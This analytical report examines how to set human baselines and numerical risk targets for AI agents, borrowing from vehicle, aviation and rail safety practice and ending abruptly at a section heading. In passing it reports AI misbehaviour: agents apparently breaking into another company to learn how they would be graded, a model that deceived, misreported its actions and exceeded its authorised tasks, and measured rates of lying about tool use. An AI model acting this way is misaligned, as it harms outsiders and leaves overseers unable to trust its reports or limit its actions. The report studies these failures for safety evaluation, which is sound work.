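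A change-failure rate is the share of software releases that cause a problem needing prompt repair, such as an outage. It counts actual failures after release, so it is more relevant than a list of human errors. But releases vary in size, and failures vary in severity, from a misplaced button to a day without sales. To use the rate as a baseline, a company would have to grade failures by severity and compare releases of similar size.

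Records of lost data usually lack a denominator. Britain's data protection regulator publishes counts of reported breaches, including emails sent to the wrong person, but not the number of emails sent correctly. Payment records are better in this respect. US federal agencies audit samples of payments and report improper payments as a share of the money spent. However, this measure counts one wrong payment of $1 million as much as 1,000 wrong payments of $1,000, and it includes payments that lacked proper documents or were based on false information from the recipient. An agent's rate of mistaken transfers is comparable only with the part caused by processing mistakes.

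### Twice as many changes at the same revert rate

He et al. provide some of the most detailed workplace data on people using AI tools. They followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Among the 564 developers with enough months of activity to analyse, active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

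He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes declined slightly.

Failures would have increased even at a constant revert rate. If 2 per cent of pull requests had been reverts throughout, the average developer's reverts would have risen from 0.42 a month to 0.89, and the company's total would have risen 3.1-fold, in line with its pull requests. The actual rise per developer was smaller. In a statistical model of each developer's output, reverts increased 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold, which implies that the revert rate fell by about a fifth.

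This is mildly reassuring about AI-assisted work, but it is weak evidence about harm. The study counted pull requests that undo an earlier change, which does not show whether a person or an AI tool wrote that change. Someone also has to notice a problem before a change is undone. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. He and colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss defects and incidents.

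### Why speed changes the comparison

Suppose a person needs 30 minutes for a task and an agent needs 3, and each causes one loss in 10,000 tasks.

| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per hour | 2 | 20 |
| Losses per 10,000 tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Losses per 10,000 working hours | 2 | 20 |

The agent's hourly rate is ten times higher, even though a customer with a fixed list of tasks faces the same risk from either. Goodall's figures show the same effect in traffic. Buses have nearly twice as many police-reportable crashes per mile as cars but about a fifth fewer per hour, because they travel more slowly.

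For work that people would do anyway, the rate per task or per matched action is fairer. But cheap, fast agents may lead customers to order more work, and a company that orders ten times as many tasks should expect ten times as many losses. The developer should therefore publish the expected number of losses a month alongside the comparison with people.

Speed can also make each mistake more harmful. If nobody notices a wrong setting for an hour, a person may have repeated it in 2 tasks and an agent in 20. A test that uses isolated tasks would not measure this difference.

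### How to run a matched comparison

Agents and people rarely get the same work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, possibly because the agents' changes were narrower. In another study, He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to a decision. The studies cover different projects, so both results could be right, but neither measures which changes are safer.

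Driving offers a partial model. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports Cruise's claim of 65 per cent fewer collisions. Unlike a national average, this baseline matched the city and the type of service.

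The illustrative service could go further by randomly assigning tasks to agents or engineers. It would take the tasks from its customers' normal queue, group them by type and permission, and randomize within each group. Engineers would keep their usual AI tools if those are part of the chosen baseline. Agents and engineers would have the same instructions, access, deadlines and review, and reviewers would not know whose work they were checking.

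The agent and the human it is compared with also need the same safeguards. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical automated car that has 10 per cent fewer deaths than the average human-driven car, entirely because it has automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. A person driving the same car would do better than the computer. They call this a risk subsidy. Similarly, an agent with hourly backups could look safer than an engineer with weekly backups, even if the agent deleted more data by mistake.

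Graders should not know whether a person or an agent did the work either, and removing names may not be enough to hide this. At He and colleagues' company, 78 per cent of AI-labelled pull requests had titles that fitted a recognisable pattern, compared with 63 per cent of the others. Graders should therefore see the state of the affected systems before and after each task, without the worker's messages. They should apply severity rules the service fixed in advance, and search equally hard for damage from agents and people over the same 90 days. At the end, they can guess whether a person or an agent did each task. If they are right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

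Engineers may be more careful when they know someone is studying them, which would make the human baseline too low. The service can check for this by comparing their study results with records of ordinary work.

Severe events are too rare for a small experiment. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 4 and 8 per 100,000 actions, a study would need nearly 600,000 actions in each group. Detecting a difference between 20 and 40 realised losses per 100,000 would take about 120,000 in each group. A matched study is therefore more practical for breaches and ordinary losses, while the baseline for severe events will probably have to come from records that several companies pool.

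### A baseline for the illustrative service

Suppose the service's customers pool the records of their engineers, who use AI tools and follow normal review. The engineers took 300,000 consequential actions and caused 12 severe events, meaning losses at the top level of the severity ladder.

| Type of action | Human actions | Severe events | Severe events per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to customers | 180,000 | 1 | 0.6 |
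| Changes to live software | 84,000 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Changes to live databases | 30,000 | 4 | 13.3 |
| Deletions from live databases | 6,000 | 3 | 50 |
| All consequential actions | 300,000 | 12 | 4 |

The baseline is 4 severe events per 100,000 actions, with a 95 per cent interval of about 2.1 to 7.0 if the events are independent. It is not comparable with the agents' rate of 20 realised losses per 100,000, which also includes less severe losses.

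The engineers in this example take the same mix of actions as the agents. If deletions rose from 2 to 5 per cent of the agents' actions and messages fell by the same amount, the human baseline for the new mix would be 5.5 per 100,000. The service would need to recalculate the baseline even though the engineers' work had not changed.

Choosing careful engineers as the comparator would change the figure too. Suppose an engineer had skipped a required check in 4 of the 12 events. The service would have to remove every action with a skipped check, including those where nothing went wrong. If a random sample showed that engineers skipped checks in 20 per cent of all actions, the service would remove 60,000 of the 300,000 actions, leaving 8 events in 240,000 actions, or 3.3 per 100,000. Removing only the 4 events would give 2.7 per 100,000, which is too low because the denominator would still include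 the other actions with skipped checks. Goodall needed samples of ordinary driving for the same reason.

The interval also does not account for reporting errors. If the records contain only three quarters of the severe events, the engineers caused 16, and their rate is 5.3 per 100,000. Agents' logs are usually more complete than records of human work, so an uncorrected comparison could make the agents look worse than they are.

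### Harms that no employee would cause

A serious objection to any human baseline is that comparing totals can hide differences in the kind of harm. Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. Goodall makes a similar point about a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

Cruise ran into this problem in practice. One of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, according to Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Cruise had to shut down its operations even though it claimed, based on its data, to be much safer than human drivers, according to an interview in Autonomous Vehicle International. Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers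 also make such mistakes.

Agents can differ from employees in similar ways. An engineer may delete the wrong table, but hardly any would break into another company to find out how their work will be graded, as OpenAI's agents apparently did in July. The usual reply is to compare each severity level and each group of victims separately. Suppose the service's agents also cause 12 severe events in 300,000 actions:

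| Who suffers the loss | Events caused by engineers | Events caused by agents |
|---|---|---|
| The company that ordered the work | 11 | 7 |
| That company's own customers | 1 | 3 |
| Outsiders with no connection to the work | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The breakdown shows that the agents may be shifting harm from companies that chose to use them to people who did not. Deciding whether that shift is acceptable is partly up to whoever sets the target.

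The reply works when each group has enough events, but severe events are rare, and splitting them makes the counts even smaller. If agents and engineers were equally likely to harm outsiders, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the agents caused both events. More data would eventually settle the matter, but only after more outsiders had been harmed. Until then, the service has to examine the two events and ask what a reasonable engineer would have done. If the agents broke into an outsider's system, the service should treat that as a reason to stop and fix them, even though their total matches the human baseline.

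## Setting a numerical target for residual risk

In the illustrative service, engineers cause 4 severe events per 100,000 consequential actions. Agents that matched this rate would leave customers no worse off on average. But the service might reasonably aim for a lower rate, and for some kinds of harm there is no human record to match. Older industries have four main ways of deciding how much residual risk is acceptable. All four were developed for deaths and injuries, so each must be extended to cover lost data, lost money or breaches of privacy.

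### Four ways to fix a number

One way to set a target is to require a new system to be at least as good overall as the system it replaces. In European transport this principle is called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton of the car supplier Bosch points out a weakness: one could argue that a self-driving car is a fundamentally new technology and doesn't replace the human driver. The same doubt applies to agents. An agent that repairs databases replaces an engineer, but one that rereads every old invoice overnight may be doing a job that nobody ever paid a person to do. GAMAB also requires a separate figure for how often people cause each kind of loss. Otherwise, fewer lost files could offset more disclosed medical records.

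A second method, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), comes from the European railway standard EN 50126. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year among children aged 5 to 15. A single technical system may add at most 1 in 100,000 a year to anyone's risk of death, which is a twentieth of the natural rate.

Data has no natural death rate, but a company could use the background rate of data loss instead. Suppose the illustrative service has 500 business customers, and hardware failure or fire causes each of them a severe loss about once in 50 years, or 2 per cent a year. A twentieth of that is 0.1 per cent, which allows one severe event every two years among the 500 customers. At 100,000 consequential actions a month, the limit would be about 0.04 severe events per 100,000 actions, roughly a hundredth of the engineers' rate. MEM is this strict because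 it ignores the value of the work and the harm people would cause if they did it instead. MEM is even harder to apply to privacy, because private records have no natural rate of disclosure.

British safety regulators use a third method, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be out of proportion to its benefit. ALARP doesn't produce a number by itself, so regulators often combine it with fixed limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to show that further reduction isn't worth the cost.

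The calculation is easier for losses of money and data than for deaths because nobody has to put a price on a life. Suppose a severe event costs a customer $200,000 on average. A second check before each deletion costs the service $20,000 a month and prevents one severe event every four months. It avoids $50,000 a month in customer losses, so the service should add it. Rehearsing every change on a full copy of the live system costs $600,000 a month and prevents one severe event every two months, which avoids $100,000 a month in losses. The service could probably justify skipping the rehearsals. For privacy, someone would have to put a price on a disclosed medical record, and the patient is unlikely to have a say in it.

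The fourth method is an absolute ceiling. In US aviation, each failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. European certification guidance explains where the figure came from. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the one in ten million equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

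A ceiling needs no human baseline, so it could cover harms that no employee would cause. But it needs an agreed definition of catastrophe, such as the permanent loss of all a company's records, and a body with the authority to set the number. In aviation, the regulator sets the number and there were decades of accident records to start from, but no such records exist for agents.

### A target for the illustrative service

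Ziosi and colleagues describe one more concept that helps here, risk-bearing capacity, which is how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. Suppose the illustrative service can afford to compensate customers for one severe event a month, at $200,000 each. It carries out 100,000 consequential actions a month, so:

target rate = events allowed ÷ exposure = 1 per 100,000 consequential actions

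This is a quarter of the human baseline. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues, who found that people might tolerate automated vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. By contrast, Kalra and Groves argued for putting automated vehicles on the road once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, because waiting leads to more deaths. For the illustrative service, a 10 per cent improvement would mean a target of 3.6 per 100,000.

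The human baseline is uncertain, which is a good reason for a wider margin. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 2.1 to 7.0, so a target of 3.6 might allow agents to cause more harm than engineers do. A target of 1 is less than half the interval's lower bound.

The losses the service can afford are a poor guide to the risk its customers would accept. If the service has 500 customers, one severe event a month gives each customer a 2.4 per cent chance of a severe loss each year, or about 1 in 42. Customers can judge that figure more easily than a rate per 100,000 actions, so the service should publish both.

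The budget is also an average. If the agents were exactly on target and the events independent, 37 per cent of months would have no severe event and 26 per cent would have two or more. One bad month is therefore weak evidence of whether the service has met its target. How much operation would be needed to show that it has is a separate calculation.

### Why a rate needs a cap on total harm

If traffic grows tenfold, to a million consequential actions a month, and the rate stays at 1 per 100,000, the service will cause ten severe events a month. The agents will still meet the target, but compensation will cost $2 million a month, ten times what the service can afford.

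The service can prevent this by setting a cap on expected harm and working out how much traffic fits under it:

maximum exposure = cap ÷ event rate

With a cap of two severe events a month and a rate of 1 per 100,000 actions, the service can take on 200,000 actions a month. To reach a million under the same cap, it would first have to reduce the rate to 0.2 per 100,000.

Waymo similarly sets a maximum mileage for its fleet when it approves a software release, and divides that mileage among cities (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*). It can allot fewer miles to a city where it is less certain of the car's performance.

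A cap can also increase harm. If the service stopped at 200,000 actions and engineers did the other 800,000, they would cause about 32 severe events a month, while agents at the target rate would cause 8. The case for a cap is strongest when no engineer would otherwise have done the extra work, or when one fault could hit many customers at once. For shared faults, the service must also limit how many customers can receive the same update before it has been in use for a while.

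A cap on one company also does not limit the total harm from all of them. Fifty services, each capped at two severe events a month, could together cause 100 a month, and only a regulator or a large insurer would be able to notice.

### Dividing the budget

A single budget for all actions would let the service offset dangerous deletions with harmless messages. The service can prevent this by giving each type of action its own share of the budget. The table shows two ways to divide a budget of one severe event a month.

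| Type of action | Actions a month | Human rate | Share in proportion to human harm | Resulting target | Target with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to customers | 60,000 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Changes to live software | 28,000 | 4.8 | 0.33 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Changes to live databases | 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Deletions from live databases | 2,000 | 50 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
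| All consequential actions | 100,000 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shares are in severe events per month, and the rates and targets are in severe events per 100,000 actions. The proportional method requires agents to be four times as safe as engineers at every type of action. Equal shares, as used in aviation, are simpler but give odd results here. Agents' messages could cause three quarters as much harm as engineers' messages, while agents' software changes would have to be more than five times as safe as engineers'. Equal shares make more sense when nobody knows the human rates.

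The service could also give a larger share to whichever type of action is most expensive to make safer, in line with ALARP. That would be cheaper, but customers who order that type of work would bear more of the risk.

Even with separate targets, a change in the mix of actions can raise the total risk. If deletions rose from 2,000 to 5,000 a month and messages fell by 3,000, agents exactly on target for every type would cause an average of 1.37 severe events a month, which is over the original budget. The service has to check both the rate for each action type and the total.

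Less severe losses need a separate budget. Suppose the service can set aside another $50,000 a month for ordinary losses, which average $5,000 each. This allows ten a month, about half the present number. The two budgets should stay separate because one severe event costs as much as 40 ordinary losses, and money left over from a month with few small mistakes shouldn't be used to cover a severe loss such as a destroyed database.

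The largest events need a tighter limit. One option is to reduce the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of customers harmed. If the service allows one severe event a month, it would allow an event that harms at least ten customers once in ten months, and one that harms at least 100 about once in eight years. Dutch guidance for hazardous plants is stricter. It allows accidents that kill 100 people only a hundredth as often as accidents that kill ten. Under that rule, the service could harm ten customers at once about once in eight years, and 100 about once in 830 years. A shared fault with a 1 per cent monthly chance of harming all 500 customers would be five times even the proportional limit.

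### What AI developers do instead

AI developers seldom express acceptable risk as a rate of harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they most often use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specified safety measures. In early September, for example, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that this means the model could find new security flaws and work out how to attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human help, if it had the right tools and access.

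A threshold like this describes what a model could do, not how often an agent using the model would delete the wrong table. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds leave out much of what determines the actual risk, including who might attack and what defences exist, which makes it hard to judge how strong the safety measures need to be. They also note that companies often leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires.

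A threshold is more practical than a rate for some dangers, such as mass-casualty attacks, because nobody can wait for several attacks to estimate how often a model will help cause one. Lost data and wrong payments are much more common, so a developer could estimate their rate by counting events.

Another approach is to measure marginal risk, the difference between a system's risk and a baseline. Developers choose different baselines, including human performance, the world before the technology, their own previous model and competitors' models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, for example, used GPT-5.5 as the baseline for how often the model went beyond users' intentions. A company that compares each model only with the last one can let risk grow unnoticed. If it accepts 10 per cent more harm with each release, the tenth release after the original will cause 2.6 times as much harm as the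 original did.

Developers also describe risk in words. The EU code accepts estimates such as "moderate" or "critical", or combinations such as "unlikely" and "high impact". It also accepts a range of probabilities multiplied by a range of damage in euros, which would be close to a usable target if the developer also stated the period or amount of work the probabilities cover.

In September, OpenAI used both a comparison with the model's predecessor and a verbal standard in deciding to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1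 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, in the Free Press Journal, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The press accounts do not name the evaluations or give any rates or passing level. Mint adds that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

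The decision shows that a company can hold back a product without a numerical target. But outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard. If OpenAI later releases a successor, outsiders won't be able to check whether the model improved or the standard dropped.

### Scores without a unit

Some proposals contain numbers, but these do not always measure harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which an organisation considers a system acceptable because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's limit of 0.25.

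The example doesn't specify what the score of 0.18 measures. A system that causes 0.18 severe losses a year might be very safe, but one with a 0.18 chance of a severe loss in each task would be unusable. Without a unit, nobody can multiply the score by expected traffic to predict the harm, compare it with human performance, or check it against later losses.

The example is only a short illustration of how a threshold argument works, and elsewhere the paper asks developers to define their metrics, account for uncertainty and justify their thresholds. Its case study, in which an AI system replaces one of two reviewers of government tenders, does have a unit, the percentage of assessments in which the two reviewers were inconsistent. The rate was 2.8 per cent for the AI and a human reviewer and 3.0 per cent for two human reviewers, and the limit was 5 per cent.

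This is much better than a bare score, but it has problems. Two reviewers can agree on the wrong supplier, so inconsistency is a weak indicator of harm. The test used 200 synthetic tenders, and if each counted once, the difference between 2.8 and 3.0 per cent would be less than one tender. The limit is also looser than the human baseline, so a system with 5 per cent inconsistency would pass even though it was two thirds more inconsistent than the process it replaced.

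Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, produce much larger scores. They follow a fault through a system, for example from a corrupted loan document to a bank agent's decision and then to a customer, and calculate:

risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) ÷ control effectiveness

Reachability is how exposed the path is to an attacker, exploitability is how feasible the attack is, and amplification is how far the damage spreads. Control effectiveness is the chance of catastrophe without the safety controls divided by the chance with them. Once a fault has entered a warehouse robot's system, the controls reduce the chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 77 to 51 per cent, so their effectiveness is 1.527.

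The robot's final score is 2,563,283 and the bank agent's is 966,412. Karim and colleagues caution that the scores are not calibrated to money or physical damage and that readers should use them only for comparison. Even the comparison depends heavily on the severity and amplification values they assumed, which are 1.8 million and 1.65 for the robot, and 0.9 million and 1.25 for the bank agent. Dividing each score by its two values leaves about 0.86 in both cases, so nearly all of the difference between the scores comes from those inputs.

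The method may still help an engineer decide which control to improve first, since that depends on how the score changes within one system. To use it as a release criterion, a developer would have to measure frequency in events a year and severity in dollars. The result would be an expected annual loss, and a customer could decide whether that was too much.

### The case against a single net target

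Even with a proper unit, a single limit on total harm has serious weaknesses. Koopman and Widen make the fullest case against it for vehicles. They accept that automated cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this is not enough.

One objection is that a system can reduce total risk while moving risk onto people who are already vulnerable. Burton gives the example of a car that is more likely than a human driver to hit highway construction workers. Most kilometres of highway have no workers on them, so these crashes would hardly affect the average, but courts and the public would probably not tolerate them. A European Commission ethics report that Koopman and Widen cite recommends that no category of road user face more risk, even if total risk falls.

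In the illustrative service, a separate limit could protect outsiders who never agreed to use an agent, but it can't be derived from the human records. Engineers harmed no outsiders in 300,000 actions, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 1 per 100,000, equal to the agents' entire target. Someone has to choose the limit directly, preferably with outsiders represented. A rule that no group may be worse off would be too strict, because it could block a system that prevented many losses but slightly increased the risk to a few people. Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding risk transfer may reduce the total safety benefit.

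A good average can also hide negligence. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent but cause every remaining death by rolling through a stop sign. They argue that the law would not excuse a human driver for a negligent death because of a good record. US regulators treat products similarly, usually ordering recalls because of a specific dangerous behaviour. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars that didn't stop fully at stop signs, regardless of their overall crash rate.

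Their remedy is to keep two counts. The car should be at fault in crashes less often than human drivers are, and it should also crash less often overall. The second count matters because a car that brakes for no reason may cause other drivers to hit it from behind without being legally at fault. An agent could likewise send engineers so many confusing approval requests that they approve a harmful one. The engineers might get the blame, but the loss should still count against the agent.

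The third objection is that the worst events happen too rarely for a service to verify a target by counting them. When Koopman and Widen wrote, the United States had about one road death per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each. Injury crashes are frequent enough to measure sooner, but a faulty update could cause a cluster of deaths that the earlier injury rate did not predict. If the illustrative service adopted a limit of one very large event in 830 years, it could not plausibly operate long enough to show that it had met the limit. For such events, the service has to rely on conditions it can check directly, such as whether an agent has permission to delete backups.

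### Several criteria at once

Koopman and Widen would require an automated vehicle to meet six criteria at the same time. The second column lists a possible equivalent of each for the illustrative service.

| Criterion for vehicles | Possible version for the illustrative service |
|---|---|
| Less harm overall than human drivers, like for like | At most 1 severe event per 100,000 consequential actions, with the same safeguards as engineers |
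| No added risk for vulnerable groups | Separate limits for customers' own customers and for outsiders |
| Almost no negligent driving | A very low limit on actions that skip a check a reasonable engineer would make |
| Conformity with industry safety standards | An independent audit against the security and software standards that customers already use |
| No unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour | A recorded decision on each known type of failure, including the cost of fixing it |
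| Ethics, transparency and accountability | Published incident reports, and no blaming an engineer who had seconds to approve an action |

The first three can have numerical limits. The others depend on whether the service has done specified work, which an auditor can check before there is any record of harm.

Waymo already reviews a set of twelve criteria before each release, according to Favarò and colleagues. One compares the predicted rate of collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with an adjusted human benchmark. Another covers whether the car avoids collisions that other road users start, and a third covers its behaviour around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Others cover traffic rules, cybersecurity, cars that block the road, and rare situations that could cause serious injury. Some are about process, such as whether engineers have resolved every known safety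 problem within a set time.

Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the evaluation. Specialists recommend the targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them, and a safety board approves both the targets and the release. The board makes an overall judgement instead of combining the results into one number, because Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total "not currently achievable" for risks from so many different sources.

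Using several criteria deals with most of the objections to a single target, but it gives the company a lot of discretion. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. It also says that no criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the board treated a poor result on one criterion as decisive or let good results on others make up for it.

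Adding criteria also makes it more likely that a safe agent fails by chance. If a safe agent has a 95 per cent chance of passing each independent test, it has a 74 per cent chance of passing all of six tests and a 54 per cent chance of passing all of twelve. Blocking a safe agent does harm if the engineers who do the work instead cause more losses than the agent would have.

The illustrative service can reduce both problems by deciding and publishing in advance how it will respond to each failure. A confirmed break-in to an outsider's system would stop the release regardless of the other results. Missing the target for one type of action could lead to a narrower release, just as Waymo can exclude dense fog from a car's operating scope. An agent that met its targets for messages and software changes but not for deletions could start work without permission to delete anything.

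## Predicting the deployed rate before release

A developer has to decide whether to release a new agent before the agent has done any real work, so there are no losses to count. The developer can test the agent in situations it chooses, but to forecast the event rate from the results, it also has to know how often those situations will arise in deployment.

### From situations to a rate

Engineers can forecast an automated car's crash rate by dividing driving into scenarios, such as another car cutting in. For each scenario, they estimate how often it arises and how likely the car is to crash when it does. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) gets the first number from recorded driving, by searching for combinations of tags such as a lane change and a slower vehicle, and counting the matches per hour. Simulations and track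 tests can supply the second number. The forecast is a sum over all situations:

event rate = sum of (how often a situation arises per unit of exposure × chance of harm when it does)

If another car cuts in once an hour and the system crashes in one of every ten million cut-ins, cut-ins contribute one crash per ten million hours. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also multiplies each term by crash severity, which gives the vehicle's total risk within its operational design domain.

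*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets a maximum rate for each scenario at each level of severity. A developer would still have to check the total rate, as with separate targets for each type of action.

The same sum works for agents. Suppose the illustrative service sorts its consequential actions into three situations:

| Situation | Times it arises per 100,000 actions | Chance of a loss each time | Expected losses |
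|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction makes clear what to change | 80,000 | 0.005% | 4 |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 19,900 | 0.05% | 10 |
| Test programs use the live database | 100 | 6% | 6 |
| All consequential actions | 100,000 | 0.02% | 20 |

The rarest situation, involving shared databases, accounts for one action in 1,000 but 30 per cent of the losses. The predicted loss rate therefore depends on the expected mix of uses, which software engineers call an operational profile. If the service takes on new customers and shared databases become three times as common, losses will rise from 20 to about 32 per 100,000 actions, even though the agent hasn't changed.

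A benchmark percentage measures only the chance of harm. If a benchmark contained equal numbers of cases from the three situations, the agents would cause a loss in about 2 per cent of them, a hundred times the real rate. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) argues that measures with and without these weights give roughly equivalent results when engineers compare highly automated vehicles with each other. Even if the same is true of agents, comparing two agents can't show whether either meets a limit of 1 severe event per 100,000 actions.

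### What replayed incidents can measure

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilds incidents from public reports. The project, ROGUE-AI, normally pairs each incident with a control that keeps the task but removes the hazard blamed in the report. A program checks the final state of the files and accounts, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's description of what it did.

Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of incident sessions, but in at most 1 per cent of control sessions. This is good evidence that the hazards cause the harm, but neither figure is the rate of harm in deployment.

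Every incident session contains a hazard that somebody has already reported, and the researchers chose incidents to cover many types of failure, whether common or rare. Nobody has counted how often these hazards arise in real sessions. Suppose an agent causes harm in 25 per cent of sessions with such a hazard. It would cause harm in 250 of every 100,000 real sessions if 1 in 100 contained a hazard, and in 2.5 of every 100,000 if 1 in 10,000 did.

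The control sessions leave out the hazard blamed for the harm, while ordinary work contains some hazards. There are also too few control sessions to measure a low rate. One model caused harm in 1 of 549, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 1,000 harmful sessions per 100,000. The researchers warn that harm rates from their simulated environments may misstate a product's risk.

The rebuilt incidents are more useful for finding known mistakes that a new model still makes. A developer can run the whole set on one model for between $0.54 and $47, then estimate from its own records how often customers' systems contain each hazard.

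### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that takes the mix of situations from real use. OpenAI takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It deletes everything after each sampled message and has the candidate model write the next response.

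An automated audit then searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each known kind, a language model grades every response against a fixed definition, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the share they flag with the forecast. The graders' mistakes affect both figures, so a close match shows that the forecast predicted the flagged rate, which may differ from the true rate of misbehaviour.

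Because the sample is random, it contains situations roughly in proportion to how often they occur, so the developer doesn't have to list them or estimate their frequencies. Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, using 20 categories of misbehaviour. They excluded traffic from business accounts, the API and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so the main results mostly concern chat.

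Williams and colleagues tested whether deployment simulation could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Five cases account for the whole difference, and three of these concern extremist content, where no model failed any of the challenging prompts, so the prompts predicted no change.

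With less work, a developer can forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Deployment simulation did not beat this forecast overall for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers can't use this pattern to decide which forecast to trust, because they learn which rates have changed only after release.

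The forecasts for individual categories ranged from very good to very poor:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior was forecast to become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the observed rate was 21 times the forecast. If the forecast for the illustrative service were too low by the same factor, agents forecast to meet the target of 1 severe event per 100,000 actions exactly would cause 21.

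To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Users' requests were then the same in the simulation and in real use, so any remaining error had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including this one. Without it, the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the cause was a difference between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, which it has since corrected. Only forecasts for later releases can show whether the correction was enough.

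OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold and describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. The team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026 but replaced them in April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team had looked at the real rates by then, so the test was fair in that respect. But a developer deciding whether to release a model can use only the forecasts it has at the time.

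### One turn at a time

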